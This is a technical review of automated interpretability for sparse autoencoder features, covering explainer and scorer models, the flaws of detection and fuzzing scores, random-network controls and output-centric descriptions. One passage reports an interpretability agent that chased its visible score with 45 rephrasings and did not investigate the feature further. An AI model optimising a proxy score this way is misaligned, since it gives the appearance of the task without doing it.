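The embedding score uses a small model to turn the description and each passage into lists of numbers, without a scorer that reasons about the description. The passages whose numbers are most similar to the description's count as predicted activations.

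The post's summary compares 58 percent for the experts with 82 percent for the agent and 84 percent for Delphi. This overstates the gap, because the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages over all three scores. The experts' average over the same three scores was 67.6 percent.

That is still a poor result for people who had more evidence and more time per feature. It is close to what a worthless description would score on detection and fuzzing. When Paulo and colleagues gave features the descriptions of other features, the median score was 0.51 on both measures, and a quarter of these descriptions scored 0.57 or more on fuzzing. The comparison is loose because the models and scorers differ, but it is very hard to believe that experts who had steered the features described them little better than chance.

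Human authorship alone doesn't explain the low scores. Paulo and colleagues collected human descriptions of 100 features. Their median scores were 0.74 on detection and 0.75 on fuzzing, level with those of Llama's and Claude's descriptions. On simulation, the human descriptions scored 0.36, against about 0.30 for each model's. The experts in the later comparison followed the audit's five criteria, so they included edge cases, boundaries and effects on output. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer penalises these additions.

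### Why a correct description of output scores badly

Feature 11 shows how this could happen. The human description, that the feature predicts a next token related to applications, scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 percent. Paulo and colleagues print Delphi's detection prompt in full, and its wording makes the likely steps behind these scores fairly easy to follow.

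1. The prompt calls the description "a certain feature of text", gives "male pronouns" as an example, and asks the scorer which of five passages possess the feature.
2. The human description isn't about a property of the text. It concerns what Gemma 2 2B expects to come next. To apply it as intended, the scorer would have to work through each passage token by token and judge whether Gemma would expect a word about applications there.
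3. It is much easier to look for words about applications in the passage. This works only if the writer chose the word that Gemma expected and the excerpt is long enough to include it.
4. In every other active passage the scorer answers "no". Each of these answers counts against the description, even though the description is correct about the feature.
5. Delphi's description names things that are visible in the passages, so the scorer can recognise many more of them.

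A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the test contains equal numbers of active and inactive passages. If h is the share of active passages that the scorer recognises and f is the share of inactive ones that it wrongly accepts, then

accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2

Randomly chosen inactive passages will rarely mention applications, so we assume that f is zero. An accuracy of 55 percent then means that the scorer recognised only 10 percent of the active passages. We would expect this if a word about applications followed the active token one time in ten and the scorer looked only for such words. A feature can make a word ten times as likely and still leave it improbable. Under the same assumption, Delphi's accuracy of 85.5 percent corresponds to recognising 71 percent of the active passages.

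Fuzzing probably has the same defect. An output feature activates on a token that comes before the word it promotes. If the marked token were "mobile" or "our", a scorer looking for words related to applications might well reject a correct mark.

The scoring penalizes descriptions that leave out the input, not all those that mention the output. A description such as "words like 'mobile' or 'web' after which a term for an application is likely" would give the scorer something to look for, but the part about the output would add little to the score. To address this, Paulo and colleagues propose a score based on intervention, which tests a description against changes in the model's output.

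One reason for caution about feature 11 is that its score of 55 percent is only three points below the experts' average over all 27 features. Most of those features are presumably not output features, so something else must have lowered the scores too. For example, the human description of feature 1, that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59 percent on detection. Delphi's description, which was just the phrase "so far", scored 97.5 percent.

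This result is strange because every passage that fits Delphi's description also fits the human one. If the test was balanced, Delphi's score means that at most about 5 percent of the active passages lacked "so far", so the longer human description could score only slightly higher. But it should not have scored much lower either, unless the scorer often failed to apply it. A careful reader given the human description would easily find "so far" in a passage, but Haiku, the scorer here, apparently did not.

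The human description of feature 7, grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, was accurate when the experts tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing. Both scores are well below chance, so the scorer must have been systematically wrong, for instance by accepting odd-looking passages that don't activate the feature. The experts were also only 1.6 points behind Delphi on embedding, which would be surprising if their descriptions were bad. However, embedding is a rather crude measure. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against at least five passages each, the rank correlation with these ratings was only 0.32 for embedding, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

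Those correlations are the best evidence that the usual scores track human judgement, but the raters, like the scorer, did not see what the feature did to the output. They judged only how well a description fitted a passage and its active tokens, on a scale from unrelated to fully descriptive. *C²R* (2026), a work on training SAEs, puts people in the scorer's place. Three annotators made 450 predictions each from descriptions of 30 features, and their answers matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3 percent of the time. The scores derived from people and from the model had a correlation of 0.74. So for ordinary machine-written descriptions, replacing the model with a person changes little. It would be interesting to repeat this with the experts' descriptions, since people should score them much higher than Haiku did if the argument about feature 1 is right.

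The scores also shaped how the agent worked. Parkhamchuk and Payne built the steering tool to reveal output features, but the agent rarely used it. They explain that steering results don't improve detection or fuzzing scores, and the agent could check its score during a run. An agent that adds what a feature promotes to its description may see no gain in score, or even a loss, and can gain more by rewording. On feature 7, the agent tested four theories over five rounds, then tried 45 rephrasings in pursuit of a 2 percent improvement, without investigating the feature further.

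As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.81 across features. One would expect this if the score selected for a style, although some of the correlation must come from certain features being easier to describe than others.

The agent may have avoided steering for other reasons. It often forgot early findings in long runs, and steering at high strengths turned the subject model's text into gibberish, which is hard to learn from. Giving the same agent a score based on intervention could separate these explanations. If it began to steer regularly, the original reward was the main obstacle.

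### Unclear features as the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer another reading, in which the features themselves limit every method. An SAE feature may combine several unrelated patterns, or it may cover only part of a concept because the SAE has split the concept between features or another feature has taken over some of the concept's cases. No short description would then be accurate over the feature's whole range. The experts found that a feature's strongest activations often looked clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98 percent of the total, were much noisier.

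To test this interpretation, they sorted the 27 features by token concentration, the share of a feature's activations that falls on its most common token. The scores are averages in percent.

| Token concentration | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best method for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
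| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 |

The best available score falls from 91.6 to 76.7 percent as the activations spread over more tokens, which fits the idea that the highest possible score depends on the feature. They call this weak evidence, which seems right because most groups have only five features. A feature that activates on many different tokens could also have a clear role that none of the three methods can express in a form the scorer can use. Many output features would look like this, since the same word can follow many others.

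Unclear features also don't explain why the experts did so badly. The experts failed to catch up with Delphi even on the most concentrated group of features, which should be the easiest to describe. They trailed by 19.5 points on that group and by 16.7 points on the least concentrated one. Delphi probably hadn't reached a ceiling either, since a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent, though some of that gain may be luck in the scoring.

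*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives better evidence that many features are unclear. It uses a language model to write new texts that resemble a feature's active excerpts, then checks whether they activate the feature. Many of them don't. Human annotators, who didn't know where each text came from, compared 62 of the texts that failed with the real excerpts and called 79 percent of them indistinguishable. They said the same of 83 percent of the texts that did activate the feature.

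Low sensitivity may mean that these features respond unreliably to their own concept, or that the language model's description and the annotators' interpretation are wrong in the same way. The annotators saw only the text, and two passages can look alike while differing in a property that readers don't notice. For example, a feature that is active on hospital texts only when the next word is likely to be "among" would be inactive on most new hospital texts, and the annotators would not know why.

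Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this ambiguity by using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features are much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of SAE they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, even though the reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variance in the activations. The fourth kind recovered 43 percent. If SAEs for real language models do nearly as badly, many of their features have no true description, and a better explainer won't help with those.

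### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Scores often don't collapse when the subject model has random weights, which suggests that they don't depend on whether a feature does anything useful in that model. A comparison from 2025 covers trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some random versions use the weights from before training, and others replace the trained model's weights with random ones, either including or excluding the vectors that represent the tokens. Each version has its own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama-v2. EleutherAI's software generates the descriptions, which receive fuzzing and detection scores for samples of 100 features.

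In many settings, random and trained models get similar scores, and for the 410-million-parameter model the scores don't distinguish the two. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens makes little difference. The scores are probably similar because a random network still treats the same token in the same way each time, so an SAE can find features that respond to a single token, which are easy to describe and score. Trained models also have features that respond to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions. Such features are rare in random models, but averaging scores over features hides this difference.

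A network with random weights can't make useful predictions, so its output features have no sensible effect on the next token for a description to capture. If descriptions of these features score as well as descriptions of a trained model's output features, the scores can't be measuring whether a description captures a feature's effect on the next token.

Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar result by making parts of the SAE random while leaving the language model intact. They tested three versions, one with the decoder's directions fixed at random values, one where those directions could move only slightly from their random starting point, and one with the encoder fixed. They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, although these scores come from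 single runs.

The scores are somewhat informative. Paulo and colleagues tested an untrained SAE on a trained model, and its median scores were 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, only slightly above those of mismatched descriptions. A high score therefore means that something about the feature's input is predictable, but we can't infer from it whether the subject model uses the feature as the description suggests.

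Descriptions from random networks also help check the explainer, because any subject matter in them must come from the text. In layer 4 of an untrained Pythia-6.9b, one feature is active on the word "papers". Its strongest excerpts concern abrasive papers, a student's essays, and the documents for a vehicle. The explainer, a Llama model, named the word but also associated the feature with academic and court documents and with writing, research and education. In a fully randomised version of the same model, a feature in layer 20 activates most strongly on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as representing individuals or entities with authority over something. A network with random weights has learned nothing about education or authority, and the word alone would have described both features better.

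## Experiments that change the explainer's evidence, instructions or training

The descriptions of "papers" and "Stark" show that an explainer can add subject matter that the network never learned, but not whether it did so because of its own tendencies or because of something in the excerpts. To find out, researchers would have to change the excerpts while keeping the explainer and its instructions fixed, or the reverse. Several groups have made such changes, but mostly to raise scores rather than to learn why descriptions go wrong.

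### Adding strengths, promoted tokens and reasoning

In its 2024 trials, EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B to describe SAE features of GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. It tried supplementing the excerpts with the feature's activation strength on each marked token and a list of the tokens that the feature promotes. It also tried chain-of-thought instructions, which asked the explainer to write out its reasoning before answering. The explainer listed a few marked tokens, then what the excerpts had in common, then the promoted tokens, before writing a description.

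The extra information didn't significantly raise the scores. The explainer tended to overthink and focus on irrelevant details, which made its descriptions vaguer. EleutherAI suggests that the explainer may have been too small, or that running it at reduced numerical precision may have worsened its performance.

Paulo and colleagues later repeated part of this on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, without the promoted tokens. These are their median scores.

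| Explainer's prompt | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts without strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Excerpts with strengths | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

This result may be evidence against the idea that explainers go wrong because they lack information about activation strengths. Strengths concern the input, and a better description of the input should score higher. The result is much weaker evidence about promoted tokens, because describing a feature's output does little to raise detection and fuzzing scores.

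Another problem with the fuzzing scores in the 2024 trials was that the scorer recognised almost none of the wrongly marked excerpts, as EleutherAI found when it inspected features by hand. A description that named the right token would therefore have scored little better than one that named only the topic.

Chain of thought might work better with a different example. Paulo and colleagues' prompt includes a sample answer for three excerpts in which the marked words are idioms, such as "over the moon". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." In the chain-of-thought version, the sample reasoning first identifies the idioms and then adds positive sentiment as a previously missed pattern. This probably encourages the explainer to add a theme to a description that already accounts for the marked words. It would be easy to remove the sentiment from the example,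 keep the excerpts the same and see whether the descriptions change.

### A feature for feminine pronouns

EleutherAI also published part of the explainer's reasoning about one feature, L4_12420 in a Pythia model. The feature belongs to a circuit (a set of connected features that together perform a task) that classifies short biographies. The explainer received excerpts and a list of the tokens the feature promotes. In the excerpts, tokens were marked where the feature exceeded 70 percent of its maximum strength. The published reasoning shows how the explainer interpreted the excerpts before it considered the list.

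1. It described the marked tokens as various function words and punctuation marks, including prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs.
2. It looked at the tokens before the marked ones and found nothing in common.
3. It then read the promoted tokens, which were all forms of "she" and "her", such as "herself" and "hers".
4. It concluded that the feature had to do with pronouns for a female subject.

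EleutherAI describes the feature as promoting gendered pronouns. This is a clear case of missing evidence, because the explainer could hardly have found the answer in the excerpts but found it quickly once it had the list. It is also weak evidence against a strong prior for topics. The excerpts had no visible pattern, so an explainer with such a prior could easily have proposed biographies or careers, but Llama's first attempt was about grammar.

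The revised wording could still mislead. A reader who sees "pronouns related to a female subject" might expect the feature to be active on passages about women, but it is active on words like "and" or "of" before such a pronoun becomes likely. Giving the explainer the tokens a feature promotes therefore helps only if the description also says that the feature promotes them. EleutherAI recommends causal tests for features like this one. It found two more features in the same circuit that promote related words but have no interpretable activation pattern.

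### Choosing different excerpts

The sampling experiments come closer to the design we want, because Paulo and colleagues kept the explainer and its instructions the same and changed only which active excerpts it saw. They tested each description on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and on 100 inactive ones. The narrow descriptions written from the strongest excerpts were better at excluding inactive passages, but they scored lower on average in detection and fuzzing than descriptions written from the whole range.

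In one example directly relevant to topical bias, the explainer was given the strongest excerpts and described a feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects, whether in physical barriers, chemistry or computing. When given excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, it described words for separation in space or time (buffers, zones or cushions) along with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", from the television series. The detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95.

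The second list suggests that the feature mostly responds to the letters "buff", whatever the word means. If so, the strongest excerpts fitted the spelling and the meaning equally well, and the explainer described the meaning. The wider sample ruled out the narrow topic, but the explainer still listed unrelated groups of meanings instead of the spelling they share. This is harder to attribute to the excerpts and looks like a bias toward meanings over letters. However, if "zone" and "cushion" were marked in some excerpts, the feature doesn't respond only to spelling, and the explainer's list was reasonable.

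A wider sample can also hide a real topic, as it did with the feature for food and leftovers. So sampling changes how broad a description is, but it doesn't consistently move descriptions from topics to grammar or back. EleutherAI found the same pattern in scores for GPT-2, where descriptions written from the strongest excerpts did worse, which it notes makes sense when the test also covers the whole range of strengths. Paulo and colleagues found that showing more excerpts raised scores only slightly and that changing their length made no significant difference.

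### Restricting the form of the answer

A different approach limits what the explainer can write. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a small formal language. They developed it by reading thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding a component whenever they found a recurring pattern that the language couldn't express well. The language has three basic components and a way to restrict them to a context.

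| Component | Notation | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Any form of the word, such as "colors" or "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Anything in the category, such as "red" or "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}(...)` | The pattern in the brackets, but only in political text |

The explainer can put components in sequence, separate alternatives with a vertical bar, or mark a component as optional with a question mark. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

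This format makes the explainer specify whether a feature responds to a word or a subject, which free text can leave vague. However, it describes only the input. The language has no component for a token's position or for the tokens a feature promotes, though Boggust and colleagues suggest that future languages could distinguish input features from output features. It also has no component for grammatical role, so an explainer would have to write something like "preposition" as a field.

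One feature is active on variants of "expected to". Its free-text description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction about future events. Its structured description was `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, meaning any form of "expect" followed directly by "to". In a user study, participants read a description, then wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. One participant who had read the free-text description wrote a near miss about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means. The sentence doesn't express anticipation, but it activated the feature strongly.

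The study involved 24 AI practitioners and 12 features. Participants did at least as well with the structured description on nine of the features. For two of the other three, the structured description was accurate but too brief. One of these was a feature for days of the week, which responds best to full sentences, but many participants wrote only "Monday". Boggust and colleagues chose features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study measures how people read descriptions rather than how often an explainer writes accurate ones.

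To compare accuracy, they scored 100 features per layer in three SAEs, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer. The free-text descriptions follow Paulo and colleagues' format. Clarity measures whether new texts written from the description activate the feature, and faithfulness measures whether the description fits the subject model's output when the feature is steered.

| SAE | Description | Detection | Fuzzing | Clarity | Faithfulness |
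|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 25,000 features | Free text | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| | Structured | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | Free text | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| | Structured | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | Free text | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| | Structured | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Structured descriptions had average detection and fuzzing scores 0.05 to 0.09 lower than free-text descriptions, and faithfulness scores at least 0.11 lower. Boggust and colleagues call the two formats equally accurate, but their statistical test allows a shortfall of 5 percent. The structured descriptions passed that test for clarity in all three SAEs, but passed it for detection only in GPT-2.

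Structured descriptions scored lower than free-text ones on fuzzing, which depends on naming the right tokens. If a preference for topics were the main fault of free text, we would expect the structured format to help with fuzzing in particular. But the explainer also saw only 10 excerpts for a structured description, compared with 20 for free text, and had different examples in its prompt. The models knew the notation only from a short definition and made mistakes when writing and reading it, so a better description could have received a lower score. With the more capable GPT-4o, structured descriptions of 520 GPT-2 features still scored about 0.04 lower on both detection and fuzzing.

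The format could be more useful for measuring the explainer's topical bias than for improving scores. Researchers could count how often the explainer chooses a field when a symbol would be correct. Boggust and colleagues report that fields become more common in later layers and lexemes rarer, but this could reflect either the features themselves or the explainer's bias. The features that passed EleutherAI's scrambled-sentence test would help here, because any field the explainer chose for them would be an error.

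### Agents that test rival descriptions

The standard excerpts contain no near misses, but an agent can write its own, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's did. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that uses such texts to compare several descriptions of the same feature.

1. An ordinary explainer writes a first description from the feature's strongest excerpts.
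2. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 similar texts that should not.
3. It runs all 24 through the subject model and records the activations.
4. It ranks the candidate descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two groups of texts.
5. It looks for the measures on which the best description did badly, writes a revision and repeats the test, for up to four revisions.

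Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that first descriptions typically capture a broad area of meaning but miss the specific constraint, such as structural form, that determines when a feature is active. This is close to topical bias, though they don't say how many descriptions had this fault. In one case, the first description of a Gemma 2 2B feature was about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting. The revisions identified informal French phrasing, which the first description had left out.

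All four revisions also kept the reference to technology. The feature may respond partly to technology, or the agent may have carried the reference over from the first description. Informal French about cooking would be a good near miss to test which is true.

The agent's overall results give no evidence that a typical revision is better than the first description. A feature can have four revisions but only one original, so if all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time. A revision ranked first for 79 percent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 83 percent of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet, both close to chance. With GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 64 percent of 1,600 features, so the original did better than chance. A direct comparison between the original and the last revision would be more informative.

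The ranking also seems to be noisy. Two of the revisions for the French feature use almost the same words to describe informal French syntax and colloquial expressions about technology. Texts written from one of them activated the feature 2.24 standard deviations more than its controls did, while texts written from the other activated it 0.72 standard deviations less than its controls. With only 12 texts in each group, the choice between two descriptions can depend heavily on which texts the agent happens to write.

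Like Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, this agent can steer the subject model but has little incentive to, because steering doesn't count towards the ranking by default.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried their system on neurons in a small model trained on Python code. Other researchers had already worked out by hand what four of these neurons do, such as detecting single quotation marks. The system searched for neurons that distinguish 16 kinds of Python syntax and found two of the four. It then wrote and tested descriptions of the top neuron for 14 of the 16 kinds. The descriptions predicted activation correctly in 75 percent of tests on average, including 100 percent for error-handling blocks and 69 percent for class definitions.

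These results show that an agent can describe syntactic neurons fairly well, at least when it is looking for syntax. The search had already linked each neuron to a syntactic category, and the agent's instructions allow it to start from the search results, so a topical answer was unlikely. The published results do not include the accuracy of the descriptions of the two neurons whose roles were known in advance.

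### Explainers trained on existing descriptions

A model can also learn to describe a feature without reading any excerpts. In Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, the only information the explainer receives about a feature is its decoder direction. They add this direction to the explainer's activations at one layer while it reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description:

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

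Here h is the activation at a prompt token, v̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and n̄ is the average length of the activations at those tokens. α is usually 0.2, so the added direction is a fifth as long as a typical activation. The layers after this point learn to produce a description of the feature.

The training descriptions come from Neuronpedia, where an explainer wrote them from the texts that most strongly activate each feature. They are therefore input-centric, even though the model trained on them never sees those texts. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their system may inherit errors from these descriptions.

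Their filtering may make the problem worse. They kept a description only if a language model judged that the feature's excerpts shared a coherent pattern and that the description was specific and fitted them. This is a sensible way to remove bad descriptions, but it would also remove most features like L4_12420, whose excerpts have no visible pattern. A model trained on the remaining descriptions has few examples of output or positional features, and may learn to give every feature a meaning.

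The evaluation can't detect this because Meng and colleagues measure how often a new description agrees with the one on Neuronpedia. Their best model, based on Gemma 3 27B and trained on 48,000 features, agreed on 52 percent of 1,000 unseen features, compared with 1.6 percent before training, so it had clearly learned something general about decoder directions. But if Neuronpedia describes a feature as health statistics and the trained model correctly writes that the feature promotes "among", the model's description is scored as a disagreement.

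Even so, some of the trained model's descriptions are less topical than Neuronpedia's. One feature's most active token is always "forever", in many different contexts. Neuronpedia describes the feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's description is "forever". For another feature, whose most active token is always "lively", Neuronpedia describes energetic social activities and atmospheres, while the trained model's description is "lively atmosphere".

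The "forever" feature is some of the better evidence for a topical prior. Its strongest excerpts all peaked on the same word, so the Neuronpedia explainer had the evidence it needed, but it still described a meaning. The explainer's instructions may have encouraged this. Meng and colleagues chose these examples because the two descriptions differed, so we can't tell how common such cases are. In a third example, both descriptions correctly identify words that begin with "gu".

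In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe which inputs activate a given SAE feature direction in Llama 3.1 8B, again using descriptions from Neuronpedia as targets. A language model then rated how similar the new descriptions were to the Neuronpedia ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. On 1,550 features not seen in training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 and Qwen3-8B scored 70. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 59.

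Li and colleagues also used simulation, which doesn't compare the new descriptions with Neuronpedia's directly. The trained Llama model scored at least as well (0.45) as the Neuronpedia descriptions it had learned from (0.43). But they had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia descriptions, so it may work best with descriptions in that style.

Their two other tasks avoid the problem because the targets are measurements of what the subject model does. No explainer wrote them, so they can't pass on an explainer's preference for topics. In one task, they replace part of the model's activations on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from the same sentence about Rome, and the explainer predicts whether the output changes and what it becomes. In the other, the explainer predicts how the answer changes when part of the input, such as a hint, is removed. However, each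 answer concerns one input and doesn't describe what a feature does in general. Training a model to predict which tokens an SAE feature promotes would be a natural next step.

### Planting a feature with a known meaning

None of these experiments isolates the explainer's prior. The sampling trials come closest because they keep the explainer fixed, but nobody knew beforehand what the features meant. In the other experiments, the evidence changed along with the instructions or the training. A cleaner test would plant a feature with a known syntactic or positional meaning and count how often explainers describe it as a topic.

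Such a test could be quite cheap. An explainer sees only text with some tokens marked, so researchers could mark the tokens by rule and wouldn't need a subject model at all. They could mark "that" after verbs of reporting in a set of court reports, for example, and ask for a description in the usual way. If the excerpts fit the topical and the grammatical description equally well, the two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

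P(topic | excerpts) / P(grammar | excerpts) = P(topic) / P(grammar)

The ratio of topical to grammatical answers over many such features would then roughly estimate the explainer's prior odds. In practice, the marks would usually favor the grammatical description, so the estimate would tend to understate the preference for topics. Adding near misses, or excerpts about other subjects, would show how much evidence it takes to change the explainer's answer.

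The same researchers should also mark words that belong to a topic and count how often the explainer describes them grammatically, since explainers have made that mistake with television and food. For a positional feature, they would need to test the explainer both with and without each excerpt's position in its text. A topical answer would be evidence of a prior only when the explainer is given the position.

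## Descriptions made from a feature's effect on output

An explainer is usually given passages that activate a feature, but these don't show which tokens the feature promotes. For an output-centric description, the explainer reads a list of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, with or without those passages. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) introduced two ways of making this list, VocabProj and TokenChange, and tested them on about 12,000 features from four models.

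### Earlier uses of promoted tokens

Bills and colleagues experimented with next-token explanations of neurons in 2023. OpenAI's summary of that work gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it could help count sentences, and the activating text would look the same in both cases.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used promoted tokens to test descriptions rather than to write them. Anthropic's Claude described the features of a small model from text that activated them, then used each description to guess whether the feature promotes a given token. Half of the tokens were those the feature promotes most, and half were random. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for SAE features and 58 percent for neurons, where chance was 50 percent. These input-centric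 descriptions therefore contained some information about output. However, the model had only one layer, so no later layer could change a feature's effect on output.

One feature of that model is most active on "the" in mathematical text and promotes words such as "denominator" and "latter". It is also active on "special" and "this", which would be odd for a detector of "the" but makes sense for a feature that predicts the rest of a noun phrase.

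Bricken and colleagues also point out that an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them afterwards. If the tokens a feature promotes fit the text that activates it, the fit must therefore come from the model. This makes promoted tokens useful evidence that detection and fuzzing scores don't provide, since those scores can be high even for random networks.

Whole lists of logits can also reveal features that have no topic. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, some SAE features promote closing brackets, and one promotes verbs that end in "-ing". Others raise the logits of about half the vocabulary and lower the rest, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.

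### VocabProj

VocabProj is vocabulary projection with an explainer at the end. The first step is a single calculation:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, which for an SAE feature is its row in the decoder. LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output, and W_U is the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each entry of w is how much the direction adds to one token's logit. EleutherAI used the same product in its 2024 trials, but without the rescaling.

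In an invented model with two activations and three tokens, let v = (1, −1). LayerNorm subtracts the mean (0) and divides by the standard deviation (1), so v stays the same. The three tokens have equal logits before the feature acts.

| Token | Output row | Added logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| him | (0, 2) | 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −2 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
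| the | (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

To get the probabilities, the model raises e to each logit and divides each result by their total. For "her" this is 7.39 / 8.52, or 0.87. The probability of "the" falls even though its logit doesn't change, because the total rises.

The result doesn't show how strongly the feature acts, since LayerNorm would also turn (2, −2) into (1, −1). In the example, "her" is about 55 times as likely as "him", but with half the added logits it would be only about 7 times as likely. A feature's many weak activations may therefore affect the output much less than its few strong ones, even though both count as active in the usual tests.

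Gur-Arieh and colleagues then give the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to the explainer, GPT-4o-mini. They ask it to look for "a cohesive theme or concept" and to describe the vector's meaning or function in one specific sentence. They also tell it to ignore any noise in the list, such as unrelated terms, symbols or programming jargon.

These instructions would probably produce topical descriptions even from good evidence. The tokens that a formatting feature promotes most may well be brackets or line breaks, and the explainer has been told to treat symbols as possible noise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried other prompts, including one that asked for "semantic and textual patterns", but found no significant improvement. They still say their methods are sensitive to the choice of prompt.

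Another problem is that the prompt gives one list of tokens "related to a specific vector", without showing which ones the feature promotes and which it suppresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that they ignored this distinction for simplicity. The OPT neuron that is active on "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". If all three words appeared in one list, almost any reader would conclude that the neuron stands for the weather, because the explainer couldn't tell from the list that the neuron suppresses that word.

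### TokenChange

TokenChange measures the effect by running the model.

1. Take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile, run the model on them and record every token's logit at every position.
2. Run the model again with the feature clamped, which means fixed at a chosen strength.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, average the change in its logit over all 1,024 positions.
4. Give the explainer the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

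For a token t, the average in the third step is

Δ_t = (1/1024) Σ_i [ logit_t(i, clamped) − logit_t(i, normal) ]

where i runs over the positions in the prompts.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal. VocabProj shows which rows of the output matrix the feature's direction resembles, which matches the model's response only if no later layer reacts to the feature. That assumption is a reasonable approximation near the end of a model but can be badly wrong near the start. Suppose a later layer in the invented model reacts to (1, −1) by adding (−2, 2). The total change is then (−1, 1), which lowers the logit of "her" by 2 and raises that of "him" by 2. VocabProj would still put "her" at the top of its list, while TokenChange would correctly put "him" there.

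A causal measurement can still miss a large effect that occurs at only a few positions. If a feature raises the logit of "among" by 5 at ten of about 1,000 positions and has no effect on it elsewhere, the average increase is only about 0.05, so a token that rises by 0.1 everywhere would rank higher. Clamping also activates the feature in contexts where it would normally be inactive, so some of the measured changes may never occur in ordinary use.

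In practice, the two methods often lead to similar descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues left TokenChange out of their manual comparison for this reason.

### What the two methods cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that collecting activating passages for all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, assuming 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, as on Neuronpedia. VocabProj takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 140 times fewer, and requires no text.

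Their figure for TokenChange is lower still, at 9.9 × 10¹³, but it seems to cover only one feature, since it matches the compute needed for two runs on 32 prompts of 128 tokens. A single run through a text can record the activations of every neuron, whereas TokenChange needs a separate clamped run for each feature.

The 25,000 sequences contain 3.2 million tokens, about 3,100 times as many as one clamped run with the shorter prompts. TokenChange therefore takes less compute than collecting the passages for up to about 3,000 features. For all of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons, it would take about 77 times as much. Of the two methods, only VocabProj clearly takes little compute for a whole model, although TokenChange would compare better if the passages came from a much larger collection of text.

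### Combining both kinds of evidence

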